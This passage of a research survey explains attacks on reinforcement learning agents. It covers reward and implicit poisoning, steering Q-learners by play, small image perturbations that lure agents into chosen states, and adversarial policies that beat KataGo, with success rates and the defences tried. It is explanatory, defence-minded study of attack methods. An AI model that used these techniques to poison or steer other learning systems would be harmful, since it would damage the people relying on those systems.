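*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for whether an attacker can install a policy by falsifying rewards on a shrinking share of the steps. The learner represents each state-action pair as a list of numbers, called features, and the environment's rewards and transition probabilities are linear in these features. An ordinary table is the special case in which each pair has its own feature.

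The test calculates ε\*, the largest lead that false rewards can give the target actions over all other actions in the states that the target policy visits. (This ε\* is unrelated to exploration.) The false rewards must be linear in the features, stay within a fixed size, and leave the reward for every target action unchanged. If ε\* is positive, the attack works on any learner with sublinear regret, because the attacker changes rewards only when the learner departs from the target actions, and an argument like Liu and Lai's limits how often that happens. If ε\* is zero or negative, at least one standard algorithm, LSVI-UCB, withstands every attack whose total change to the rewards grows more slowly than training time.

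Shared features can make an attack impossible. Suppose each episode lasts one step and the features of the target action are the average of those of two other actions. If the reward is linear in the features, the target action's reward is the average of the other two rewards, so it can never be higher than both. If each action had its own table entry, the attacker could lower the entries for the other two.

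An attacker who doesn't know the environment can first estimate what it needs from the learner's experience. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove that the learner then departs from the target policy in at most about T^(3/4) of T episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, provided that the attack's first stage succeeds and other conditions hold. As a share of all episodes, this bound falls only tenfold when training is 10,000 times longer.

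The test was checked on three simulated control tasks: a running robot, a car on a hill and a pendulum. None of these is linear, so a neural network was first trained to produce features that make each task approximately linear. When the test predicted that an attack would succeed, the learner adopted the attacker's policy in 97% to 100% of cases. When it predicted failure, the attack failed in 88% to 93% of cases. These predictions apply to the learned features and are not guaranteed to hold for the original task. Retraining the features on the same task sometimes changed the prediction from vulnerable to robust, or the reverse.

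## Steering a learner by playing against it

An attacker who can't tamper with the learner's data, rewards or software may still be able to change its Q-values by acting in the same environment. Independent Q-learning is vulnerable to this because it treats the other players as part of the environment and averages their behaviour into its values, as it does any other randomness there.

In each round of the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −1. A learner with no memory of earlier rounds has just two Q-values, one per action, and after each round it updates the value of the action it took. The learner treats every round as complete in itself, so its update omits the usual max term and uses only the payoff as new evidence.

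Suppose the learner's Q-values are 1.5 for "cooperate" and 0.5 for "defect", and α = 0.05. The learner cooperates unless it explores. The attacker can defect nine times in a row, earning 3 each time, and the Q-value of "cooperate" will still be 0.58. A tenth defection would push it below 0.5, and the learner would switch to defecting. So the attacker stops after nine and from then on cooperates slightly more than half the time, which keeps the Q-value of "cooperate" just above that of "defect". The attacker earns about 2.5 per round and the learner about 0.5, although each would earn 2 if both cooperated.

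This is another example of state aliasing. The learner stores one value for both the rounds in which the attacker cooperates and the rounds in which it defects, and the attacker chooses how often each kind of round occurs.

### The Q-table as the attacker's state

In *Strategizing against Q-learners*, Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin (2024) turn this kind of manipulation into a planning problem. Their learner explores by *softmax*: it picks action b with probability proportional to exp(Q(b)/τ), where the temperature τ sets how random the choice is. They use τ = 0.01, so a Q-value lead of 0.05 makes one action about 148 times as likely as another. An attacker who knows the learner's Q-values can therefore usually predict its next action.

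The attacker can't read the learner's Q-table, but it can reconstruct it. It knows the learner's payoffs, update rule and initial values (all zero), and it sees every action. After each round, it works out the learner's payoff and applies the same update to its own copy, so the two tables always match.

The attacker then treats the learner's Q-values as the state of its own MDP. The reward is the attacker's average payoff over the learner's likely moves, and the next state follows from the learner's update rule. Because Q-values vary continuously, Arslantas and colleagues divide the range of each one into 100 intervals, or 20 when there are two learners, and solve the resulting finite problem by dynamic programming. With 100 intervals, a learner with two actions has 10,000 possible combinations, and one with four actions would have 100 million.

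They prove that the error from this rounding is at most

Δ √B × u_max / (τ (1−γ)³)

where Δ is the largest total rounding error in the Q-values, B the number of actions the learner has, u_max the largest payoff in absolute terms, and γ the attacker's discount factor, which they set to 0.8. For two actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, and 100 intervals represented by their midpoints, the bound is about 177. The attacker's total discounted payoff can't exceed 5, so the bound guarantees nothing here. The low temperature is partly to blame, since near a tie a tiny difference in Q-values changes the learner's behaviour a lot. The evidence that the method works has to come from the simulations.

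Arslantas and colleagues ran 100 trials of each game with α = 0.05, and compared an attacker who steers with a player in the same position who just uses Q-learning:

| Game | Payoff with Q-learning | Payoff with steering | Effect on the learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, one learner | 0.1041 | 0.2051 | cooperate while the attacker defects |
| Random zero-sum game, one learner | 0.4465 | 0.5340 | lose what the attacker gains |
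| Shared aims, two learners | 0.1593 | 0.2396 | each gains as much as the attacker |
| Opposed aims, two learners | −0.1470 | −0.0810 | each falls from 0.1470 to 0.0810 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the frequency of cooperation fell from 95% to 60%. The attacker did better because it got the learner to cooperate in rounds when the attacker defected, so the drop doesn't mean the learner became tougher. The attacker's discount factor of 0.8 put almost 99% of the weight on the next 20 rounds, and an attacker that gave later rounds more weight might do better.

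In the game with shared aims, steering helped every player, so it is hard to call the method itself an attack. The learners' losses in the other games come from the players' conflicting interests.

Two players with opposite payoffs competed over a third, who used Q-learning. One player earned 0.4995 when it alone steered and 0.5092 when its opponent steered too. This increase should be read cautiously, because an opponent that plays optimally should never do worse than it would by Q-learning against a player who fully exploits it. The difference may come from rounding, chance or the way the averages were taken.

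These repeated games have no environment state that changes from round to round, so the attacker steers only the learner's sequence of actions and payoffs.

### Fixed strategies against a learner with memory

A learner that remembers the last round does have states, namely the four possible outcomes of that round, and the attacker's moves help determine which one comes next. Hao, Li and Zhou (2018), in *Payoff Control in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, show how much a player can achieve here without tracking any Q-values. Their attacker cooperates with fixed probabilities p₁ to p₄ after the outcomes CC, CD, DC and DD, where C is cooperate, D is defect, and the attacker's move comes first. If v₁ to v₄ are the long-run shares of these outcomes, then

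(p₁−1)v₁ + (p₂−1)v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄ = 0

whatever the learner does. The reason is that, over a long game, the attacker must switch from cooperating to defecting about as often as it switches back. By choosing its four probabilities, the attacker restricts the learner's visitation distribution, and with it the payoffs that the two of them can receive.

With the payoffs above and the probabilities 5/7, 0, 1 and 0, the equation implies that the learner can average at most 1.33 per round, which it reaches by cooperating every time. The attacker then averages 2.22. Defecting every time earns the learner nothing in the long run. A learner that gets better at this game therefore becomes more useful to the attacker.

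Hao and colleagues simulated this strategy against a form of Q-learning that maximises average reward. As the learner improved its own payoff, the attacker's rose even more. They show only four games, each with a different attacker strategy, so the simulations are examples and don't measure how often such strategies work.

As with transition poisoning, a discounted Q-learner would converge to the correct values for an MDP the attacker chose, as long as the attacker's rule stays fixed and depends only on the last outcome.

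### Implicit poisoning in larger environments

*Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* extends this idea to environments with many states. The attacker takes over a player that would normally follow a default policy π₁⁰ and replaces it with another fixed policy π₁, which should differ as little as possible from the default. It has to

minimise cost(π₁, π₁⁰)

subject to ρ(π₁, π₂†) ≥ ρ(π₁, π₂) + ε

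for every deterministic policy π₂ that departs from the target policy π₂† in a state the target policy visits. Here ρ is the learner's expected discounted reward and ε the margin by which the target must win. The cost adds up the changes in the attacker's action probabilities, with the same choice of emphasis between total and largest change that Rakhsha and colleagues use for transition poisoning.

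A one-round example from the paper shows that the attacker can't always succeed. The attacker plays a or b. The learner can play a or b, or do nothing. It gets a reward of 1 for matching the attacker, 0 for playing the other action, and r for doing nothing. By default the attacker plays a, so the learner should too, but the attacker wants the learner to do nothing. If the attacker plays a with probability x, the learner's expected reward is x for a and 1−x for b, and one of these is always at least 0.5. The attack is therefore possible only if r is at least 0.5 + ε, and the attacker has to randomise.

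With r = 0.6 and ε = 0.05, the smallest successful attack is to play a with probability 0.55. This changes the probability of each action by 0.45, for a total of 0.9. A general lower bound in the paper gives only 0.2 for this case.

An attacker who watches the learner instead of committing to one policy can sometimes get around the limit. Suppose r = 0.2, where no fixed policy works. If the learner currently prefers a, the attacker plays b until the value of a drops below 0.2. With α = 0.05, this takes 32 rounds from a value of 1. The attacker then lowers the value of b in the same way, and the learner prefers to do nothing. But later exploration may raise either value again, and the attacker then has to repeat the process.

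#### Why finding the policy is hard

Even deciding whether a suitable fixed policy exists is NP-hard. The proof converts 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, into an attack that is possible exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution. As in transition poisoning, the problem is hard because the attacker changes how often the learner visits each state, as well as what it earns there. If the attacker's moves affect only the rewards, and the learner visits every state under the target policy, the problem can be solved efficiently.

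The researchers propose two methods that work without a guarantee of finding the best attack. *Conservative policy search*, which needs a model of the environment, alternates between two steps:

1. Calculate how often the learner visits each state under the attacker's current policy.
2. Treat those frequencies as fixed, find a cheaper or more effective policy, and change no action probability by more than a small amount, such as 0.01.

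The small steps keep the old frequencies roughly accurate. The second method, *alternating policy updates*, needs no model. It alternates between training neural networks for the attacker and for a simulated learner. The learner trains for five times as many episodes so that the attacker always faces a learner that has had time to adapt.

In one test of conservative search, the learner controlled the stock in a warehouse and the attacker controlled demand. By default, demand was equally likely to be anything from zero to nine items, and the target policy was to top the stock up to seven. In another test, with nine states, the learner earned more and moved more reliably when its direction matched the attacker's. The attacker went left by default and wanted the learner to go right everywhere. Conservative search found attacks that changed the attacker's default behavior much less than simple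 fixed policies did. A version that took larger steps did worse and was unstable in the warehouse. When the attacker controlled the other player only part of the time, attacks required larger changes, and below some level of influence the search found none.

The researchers tested the neural method in a task where the learner moves along a line towards a goal and can't pass the attacker. The target policy was to stop between 0.25 and 0.75 units short of the goal, which an attacker can teach by standing in the way. In a two-dimensional version, the learner could walk around the attacker, so the researchers added a penalty for coming close to it. With enough weight on success, the method installed the target policy better than simple baselines did in both versions. It had no clear advantage over them in the nine-state task.

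The learners in the neural tests used PPO, not Q-learning. The theory applies to any learner that ends up with a nearly optimal reply to the attacker's policy. A Q-learner meets this condition once its table has converged, but may not before then.

### How much the attacker has to know

The attack by Arslantas and colleagues assumes that the attacker knows nearly everything. If the attacker starts its copy of the Q-table from the wrong values, the error for an action shrinks by 5% each time the learner tries that action, so less than a tenth remains after 45 tries. The error stays for an action that the learner avoids, and the attacker needs that action's value to know how far it can push the learner before the learner switches. Wrong beliefs about the learner's payoffs are worse, because they add a new error at every update.

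Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, study an attacker who doesn't know the learner's payoffs. The learner is *no-regret*, meaning that its regret relative to the best single action in hindsight grows sublinearly with the number of rounds. The benchmark is the *Stackelberg value*, the most an attacker can earn by committing to one fixed mixture of actions when the learner plays its best reply. Earlier work had shown that an attacker who knows the learner's payoffs can get arbitrarily close to this value under mild conditions.

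If the attacker doesn't know the learner's payoffs, no method works against every no-regret learner. The proof uses two games that differ only in those payoffs. For any method, there is a no-regret learner against which the attacker reaches the benchmark in one game but falls short by a constant amount per round in the other. But the attacker can succeed if it knows enough about the learner's update rule. It first estimates the payoffs, using a share of the rounds that shrinks toward zero as the game gets longer, then commits to a mixed strategy with a safety margin for estimation errors. This works, for example, against a learner that follows a noisy gradient with known step sizes. A Q-learner with a known update rule resembles this case, but the proofs don't cover it.

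The best attack can be hard to find even when the attacker knows the learner's rule. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) considers attackers who know both players' payoffs and the learner's algorithm. Against multiplicative weights, a standard no-regret method, steering can beat the Stackelberg value by an amount that grows with the length of the game. But computing a nearly optimal sequence of moves is hard in general, even if the attacker can randomise. This suggests that the 100 million combinations for a four-action Q-learner are at least partly due to the difficulty of the problem itself, although the hardness proof concerns a different learner.

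Most of this research measures the attacker's payoff. *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* (2026) points out that it largely ignores whether the attacker can bring the learner's strategy to any point it chooses. This matters more than payoff to an attacker with a target policy.

A learning agent can also steer an opponent without knowing its Q-values exactly. *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) trains an agent on the assumption that its opponent chooses actions by softmax from Q-values. The agent estimates these values from sample games and calculates how changing its own policy would change them. For instance, if the agent defects more often after the opponent defects, defecting becomes less valuable to the opponent. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned something close to tit-for-tat, which cooperates first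 and then copies the other player's last move. The paper's implementation uses the opponent's real Q-function, though the agent could use its own estimate instead. The agents trained against current and earlier versions of themselves, so the result doesn't measure how well they would exploit an ordinary Q-learner.

### Learners that model their opponent

A learner can protect itself by keeping a separate value for each combination of its own action and the opponent's. Gallego, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning under Threats*, replace Q(s,a) with Q(s,a,b), where b is the opponent's action, and choose the action with the highest

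Σ p(b|s) Q(s,a,b)

where p(b|s) is the learner's prediction of what the opponent will do. In the opening example, the learner would no longer mix up cooperating with a cooperator and cooperating with a defector. The attacker could still mislead its predictions, but not the payoffs it stores for each pair of actions.

A *level-1* learner predicts the opponent's move from the frequencies of its past actions. A *level-2* learner assumes that the opponent is a level-1 learner, estimates the opponent's Q-values, and uses them to predict its move. These estimates are much like the attacker's copy of the Q-table, but the learner uses them for defence.

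Gallego and colleagues tested these learners in a game with two boxes, one worth 50 and the other −50. An adversary kept a running estimate of which box the learner preferred and put the reward in the other. A plain Q-learner lost because it tended to choose the box it preferred. A level-1 learner that gives more weight to recent moves broke even, and a level-2 learner made a profit. A learner that understands this adversary can win every time after the first by alternating between the boxes, because the adversary's estimate favours the last box chosen. A plain Q-learner with one state cannot store such a plan.

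The results also held when the learner had to walk to the boxes. But in the game of chicken, an opponent using WoLF-PHC, which adjusts its policy faster when it is losing, exploited the level-1 learner, while the level-2 learner came out ahead. The learner needs to reason at a high enough level for its opponent, and the required level may be unknown.

Protection can deprive the learner of the benefits of cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, the level-1 learner and a Q-learning opponent settled on mutual defection. Against a fixed tit-for-tat player, a level-1 learner without memory also ended up in mutual defection, but one that remembered the previous round learned to cooperate. The larger tables also need more training, as they do when memory is added, and the opponent partly determines which entries the learner visits. None of the opponents in these tests tracked the learner's Q-values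 and planned ahead as Arslantas and colleagues' attacker does, so it is unclear how well a level-2 learner would withstand that attack.

Another defence is to choose a learning rule that limits how much an attacker can gain by steering. A *no-swap-regret* learner could not have noticeably improved its average payoff by replacing every use of one action with another. According to *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026), an attacker can do no better against such a learner than by playing its Stackelberg strategy. The learner can still lose, but the attacker no longer gains from elaborate sequences of moves. Ordinary independent Q-learning does not have this guarantee.

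### Pricing algorithms

Economists have studied independent Q-learning in simulated markets since Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that two such learners can settle on prices above the competitive level. A firm might adopt Q-learning in the hope of such tacit collusion. Arslantas and colleagues argue that this would be risky, because a more sophisticated competitor could exploit it. Simulations in *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) similarly suggest that these algorithms are easy to fool and dangerous to use without close supervision.

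Attackers may have few chances to steer a learner in real markets. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) notes that Q-learning is too slow to learn in real time in a market, and the survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that firms use it widely for pricing. If a firm trains its algorithm in a simulator and then stops learning, a competitor can't steer its Q-values in the market.

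A competitor may still influence a learning algorithm with a single setting chosen in advance. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) studies two firms whose algorithms follow the gradient of profit instead of using Q-values. Each algorithm gradually stops charging the high price, and each firm chooses only its own learning rate. In the paper's example, charging the low price instead of the high one earns a firm 1 more if its rival's price is high and 2 more if its rival's price is low, so when one firm shifts to the low price faster, its rival does too. If both start by charging the high price 90% of the time and the rival's learning rate is 1, the firm's best rate is about 0.91, even though the low price always earns more in any single round. Learning slightly more slowly keeps the rival's price high for longer. If the low price gained more against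 a high-price rival than against a low-price one, the fastest rate would be best.

Behaviour learned against one opponent may work poorly against another. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated Calvano and colleagues' experiment, then switched learning off and paired agents from separate training runs. Coordination fell by 80%. The agents had learned to keep prices high with a particular partner, so an attacker who shapes a learner's behaviour during training can't assume that the behaviour will carry over to other opponents.

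## Luring a trained agent into a chosen state

Once training stops, the Q-values no longer change, so an attacker can influence only which states the agent reaches and what it does there. The attacker may steer the agent into a particular state because that state is harmful, or into one where training left the Q-values wrong, because the agent will act badly there without further interference.

The corridor shows how poor coverage produces wrong values that an attacker can exploit. Suppose every training episode started in cell 3, and the robot entered cell 2 only once before it learned to go right from cell 3. On that visit it went left and earned 2, so with α = 0.5 the entry for "left" in cell 2 is 1. The robot never tried "right" there, so that entry is still 0, although its correct value is 8.1. With ε = 0.1, the robot will discover this only if it picks the worse-looking action in cell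 3 and then again in cell 2, which happens about once in 400 episodes. After 400 more episodes, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that it hasn't happened.

In normal use this mistake doesn't reduce the robot's reward, because the robot goes right from cell 3 and never enters cell 2. But if an attacker puts it in cell 2, it goes left and earns 2 instead of 10. As in the earlier example of training that stops too early, the robot's data is accurate but incomplete.

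The same mistake can help an attacker who wants the robot in cell 1. Suppose this attacker can only falsify the cell number that the robot's sensor reports. If the robot's Q-values are all correct, it goes right whatever number it receives, and the attack fails. If the entry for cell 2 is wrong, the attacker can report "cell 2" at every step, and the robot will walk left to cell 1. A false observation can only make an agent take an action it would take in some state. An attacker has far more options against a neural network that takes images as input, since a tiny change to the image may change the action.

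Finding a state that an agent handles badly doesn't prove that rare visits caused the error. The network may be too small, or the state may be hard to judge even with plenty of practice. To isolate the effect of rarity, researchers would have to train two agents that differ only in how often they visit the state, then compare how the agents act there. Changes that developers made to a Go program's training come closest to such an experiment.

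### The enchanting attack

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried to bring an agent into a target state after a chosen number of steps, H. Their *enchanting attack* changes only the images that the agent sees. At each step, the attacker does the following:

1. It uses a video model, trained on recordings of the game, to predict the frame that would follow a given sequence of actions.
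2. It samples 2,000 sequences of H actions, keeps the 400 whose predicted final frames are closest to the target, and uses them to generate better sequences. After repeating this, it picks the best sequence as its plan.
3. It changes the current image slightly so that the agent's network chooses the first action in the plan.

The attacker then observes the real result and plans again, so the attack can still succeed after a failed step. The target was to change each pixel of the image by less than 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1.

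Lin and colleagues tested the attack on five Atari games: Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Q*bert and Chopper Command. The agents used either a deep Q-network or A3C, an algorithm that learns a policy directly. To choose a target state, the researchers saved the game at some point, played H random actions and recorded the final frame as the target. They then restored the saved game and launched the attack, which they counted as a success if the normalised distance between the attack's final frame and the target frame was at most 1. They used ten starting points per game and values of H from 1 to 120.

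For H below 40, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, which contain several enemies that move at random. The video model predicted these games less accurately, so the attacker was planning with a poor forecast. Even a perfect model could not predict where a random enemy will go, and the attacker can't control the enemies by controlling the agent's actions.

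It is hard to judge from the success rates how dangerous the attack is. The target states were random rather than harmful, and a frame with Ms. Pac-Man beside a ghost can look almost the same as one with her just out of reach. The researchers also give no success rate for agents that weren't attacked. In Pong, for example, much of the picture will look the same whatever the agent does, so some agents might have come close enough to the target anyway.

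The attack makes the network misread an image, so it doesn't depend on wrong values in the target state or in the states leading to it. The experiments show that an attacker can control the agent's actions through small changes to its input. They don't test whether poor coverage made this easier, because they don't compare states that were common in training with states that were rare.

An attacker can still use Q-values to decide when to act. Lin and colleagues do this in a second attack, which aims only to reduce the agent's score. They convert the Q-values into probabilities by softmax and interfere when the gap between the probabilities of the best and worst actions is large. In Pong, this happens when the ball is near the paddle. On average, attacking 25% of the steps did as much damage as attacking all of them.

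### RAT: luring an agent into a behaviour

Many harmful outcomes are hard to specify with a single image. An attacker may want a robot arm to carry an object to the wrong place, and thousands of different final images could show that outcome. *RAT* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses comparisons to teach the attacker what behaviour to aim for. The attacker again makes small changes to the agent's observations, but it needs neither a target image nor the agent's reward function.

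The method trains three components together. The first is an *intention policy*, which behaves as the attacker wants the agent to behave. To train it, a person watches pairs of short clips and says which one is closer to the desired behaviour. A reward model learns to predict these choices. If it gives the two clips total rewards of R₁ and R₂, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

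exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

With totals of 2 and 1, this is about 73%. The intention policy then learns to maximise the reward from this model.

The second component is the adversary, a network that chooses how to alter each observation within a fixed limit. It learns to make the agent, acting on the false observation, choose the same actions that the intention policy would choose in the true state. Its training minimises the average of

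h(s) × KL(agent's actions ‖ intention policy's actions)

over states in a replay buffer, where KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This training seems to require a copy of the agent's network, because it has to calculate how a small change in the observation would change the agent's actions.

The third component, the weight h(s), is a function that learns which states to emphasise, based on whether a change in the weights leads to an adversary that achieves more of the desired behaviour. For example, a robot arm may spend most of its time moving through empty space and only a few steps near a drawer handle, but those few steps determine whether the attack works. Bai and colleagues describe this weighting as adjusting the state occupancy of the replay buffer. It changes the visitation distribution in the attacker's own training, while the agent's Q-values and policy stay fixed.

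Tests of the attack used simulated robot arms that had trained for a million steps each. In one set of tasks, the attacker tried to make the arm bring an object to within 5 cm of a place far from its proper destination. In the other, it tried to make the arm do the opposite of its task, such as closing a window instead of opening it. The two main competitors were SA-RL, which trains an adversary directly by reinforcement learning, and PA-AD, which first chooses how the agent's policy should change and then looks for an observation that produces the change. Each competitor used either the reward model learned from comparisons or the true reward for the attacker's task. The table gives success rates in per cent and, for PA-AD, shows only the better of the two versions.

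| Task | RAT | SA-RL, learned reward | SA-RL, true reward | PA-AD, better version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong place: door lock | 87.0 | 39.5 | 76.5 | 4.5 |
| Wrong place: window | 72.5 | 23.5 | 99.0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong place: drawer | 76.0 | 4.0 | 57.5 | 0.0 |
| Wrong place: tap | 91.0 | 4.5 | 66.5 | 0.0 |
| Opposite task: door lock | 99.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Opposite task: window | 99.0 | 20.0 | 63.0 | 55.0 |
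| Opposite task: drawer | 92.0 | 63.0 | 81.0 | 88.5 |
| Opposite task: tap | 96.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 32.0 |

Random changes to the observations succeeded at most 5.5% of the time, so noise alone doesn't explain the results. RAT outperformed the other methods in every test except one, in which SA-RL with the true reward reached 99% and RAT's results varied widely. A program that always answered correctly compared the clips, so the experiments don't show how well the method works when humans make mistakes.

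Removing parts of the method showed that the intention policy matters most. Without it, success on four tasks fell from 81–99% to 0–22%. The weighting function, which reweights states, has a more modest effect. Removing it lowered success by 8 percentage points on one drawer task and 11 on another, made almost no difference on one tap task, and slightly improved the result on the other.

The attack also made Decision Transformers, agents that learn from recorded data, run backwards or balance on one foot in simulation. Bai and colleagues illustrate these cases with pictures but give no success rates. As with the enchanting attack, no experiment varied how often the agent visited particular states in training, so the results can't show that the agents were vulnerable because they had rarely visited certain states.

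### Opponents that win by lying down

An attacker who controls another player can create unusual observations without falsifying anything. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Adversarial Policies*, using games between simulated robots. Unlike the learners in the previous section, the agent under attack has a fixed policy, so the attacker can train against it with ordinary reinforcement learning. The attacker can observe the agent's actions but can't inspect its network.

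The agents had trained by *self-play* (practising against copies of themselves or, here, old versions of their opponents) for between 680 million and 1.36 billion steps. Each attacker trained with PPO for 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores, and earned a reward only for winning.

In one game, a runner has to reach a finish line while a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of the time, while an attacker playing as the blocker won 86% of the time. The attacker lay contorted on the ground the whole time, and the runner fell over without being touched. In a sumo game, where falling over loses the match, the attacker knelt in the middle of the ring. One agent fell while trying to tackle it in 88% of matches, but the attacker did worse than normal opponents against two other agents.

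To find out how the attacker was winning, Gleave and colleagues hid its position from the runner and showed a typical starting position instead. The runner then won 99% of the time. Against the normal blocker, hiding the opponent's position made the runner do worse. The attacker therefore won mainly by influencing what the runner saw.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model to the runner's internal network activity during games against a normal opponent. The activity during games against the attacker was very unlikely under this model, which suggests that the attacker was producing situations unlike those in training. But blockers that moved at random or didn't move at all produced activity that was almost as unlikely, and each won less than 1% of the time. These simple opponents won between 30% and 50% of the time in a penalty shoot-out game. In most of the games, though, unfamiliar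 behaviour alone didn't defeat the agent, so the attacker had to find the particular unfamiliar states that the agent handled badly.

Training the runner further against the attacker reduced the attacker's success rate to about 10%. This fits with the runner having lacked experience of such states, but the training also changed its policy in other ways. A runner retrained only against the attacker lost its ability to play well against normal opponents. Training against both kinds of opponent worked better, though the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%. New attackers then learned to beat both retrained runners at least as often as before, this time by tripping them.

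### Positions that superhuman Go programs misjudge

The robots in these games played worse than people would, so their mistakes might have reflected a general lack of skill. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) repeated the attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for Go. Players of Go take turns placing stones and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo stores no Q-values. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from each position, and a search uses these estimates to compare possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in *visits* per move.

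The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It trained against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones. When looking ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first attack got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's training. A simple rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early defeated the attack in all 1,000 test games.

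The second attack was harder to stop. The attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. Training this *cyclic attack* took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo. It won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% at 10 million visits. Even at 4,096 visits, KataGo is well above the level of the best human players. The attacker played so badly that amateurs could beat it.

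KataGo's win estimates show that the attack exploits wrong values. For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%, and the estimate often dropped only one move before the capture. The companion website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists positions in which KataGo still missed the correct move after a billion search visits.

Two other superhuman programs had the same weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and learned to use the strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving it a handicap of nine extra stones.

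#### Did rarity cause the mistake?

Self-play could plausibly explain the poor coverage. The attacker's strategy loses to ordinary opponents, so a program that trains against itself is unlikely to learn it. The program may then rarely reach the positions that would expose its error, like the robot that never returned to cell 2.

From December 2022, KataGo's developers tested a remedy by starting 0.08% of self-play games, or one in 1,250, from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. This changed the start distribution but not the rules or the reward for winning. The original attacker's success gradually fell, and by May 2023 it lost all 50 games against a new network that used just 32 visits per move.

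This is the best evidence that a lack of visits contributed to the error, because the remedy was to add visits. But it wasn't a controlled experiment, since the network kept learning from other games during those months and Wang and colleagues had no parallel version that trained for equally long without the cyclic positions. They also compared the network's activity on two positions that were identical except for one stone that completed the ring. The largest differences appeared in a few parts of one layer, and the added training changed those same parts. This helps locate the error inside the network but doesn't show what caused it.

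With more training, the attacker recovered and won 47% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different cyclic attack. If the problem was that ring positions were rare in training, the extra positions had fixed it only for some kinds of ring.

#### Three attempts at a defence

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence, along with two other defences. Each defence stopped the original attack most or all of the time, but newly trained attackers beat every defended program.

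| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | cyclic, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | cyclic, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

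In the *gift attack*, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. More search made some attacks much less effective. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research institute FAR.AI, the cyclic attack on the December 2023 network won only 27% of games at 65,536 visits. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from this attack and the gift attack to the training data, but another cyclic attacker still won most of its games against the May 2024 network.

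The second defence was much more practice against attacks. Tseng and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker. Attacks of this kind were no longer rare in its training, yet new variations still worked. Training the final attacker took 26% of the computing power used to train the defended program. A separately trained attacker took less than 5%, but its win rate fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096.

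This result makes it hard to blame rarity alone. To a human player, the variations look much alike and are equally easy to defend against. A table would need separate visits to each position, but a network is supposed to apply what it learns from one ring to another. KataGo's network did this poorly despite many examples. Any particular ring may still have been rare, so the experiment doesn't rule out poor coverage.

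The third defence changed the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods and might therefore handle large rings poorly. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. The program still lost 78% of its games to a retrained cyclic attacker, so convolution can't fully explain the weakness.

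They suggest self-play as a likely remaining cause, because practising against an identical opponent may discourage exploration. They did not test this by comparing self-play with another training method. A comment on the Alignment Forum version of *Beyond the Board* suggests instead that the attacks delay the collapse for so many moves that the network doesn't detect the problem. This would fit with the benefit of extra search, although searching further doesn't always help, since KataGo misjudged some positions even after a billion visits.

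Another weakness also hints that an agent may play badly in positions that were rare in its training. KataGo's developers had used hand-made positions to teach it a complicated opening called the "flying dagger", which earlier programs played badly. The vision transformer trained without those positions, and *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the weakness seemed to reappear in a game against a professional. But this is weak evidence, because it comes from one game and the two programs also differed in their networks and amount of training.

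#### The position in 2025 and 2026

Tseng and colleagues' results appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025. There seems to be no published test of a more recent defended version, so it is unclear whether today's KataGo is still vulnerable to newly trained attackers. The 2024 results show that stopping known attacks is much easier than preventing new ones. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them, which limited how many variations it could be trained against.

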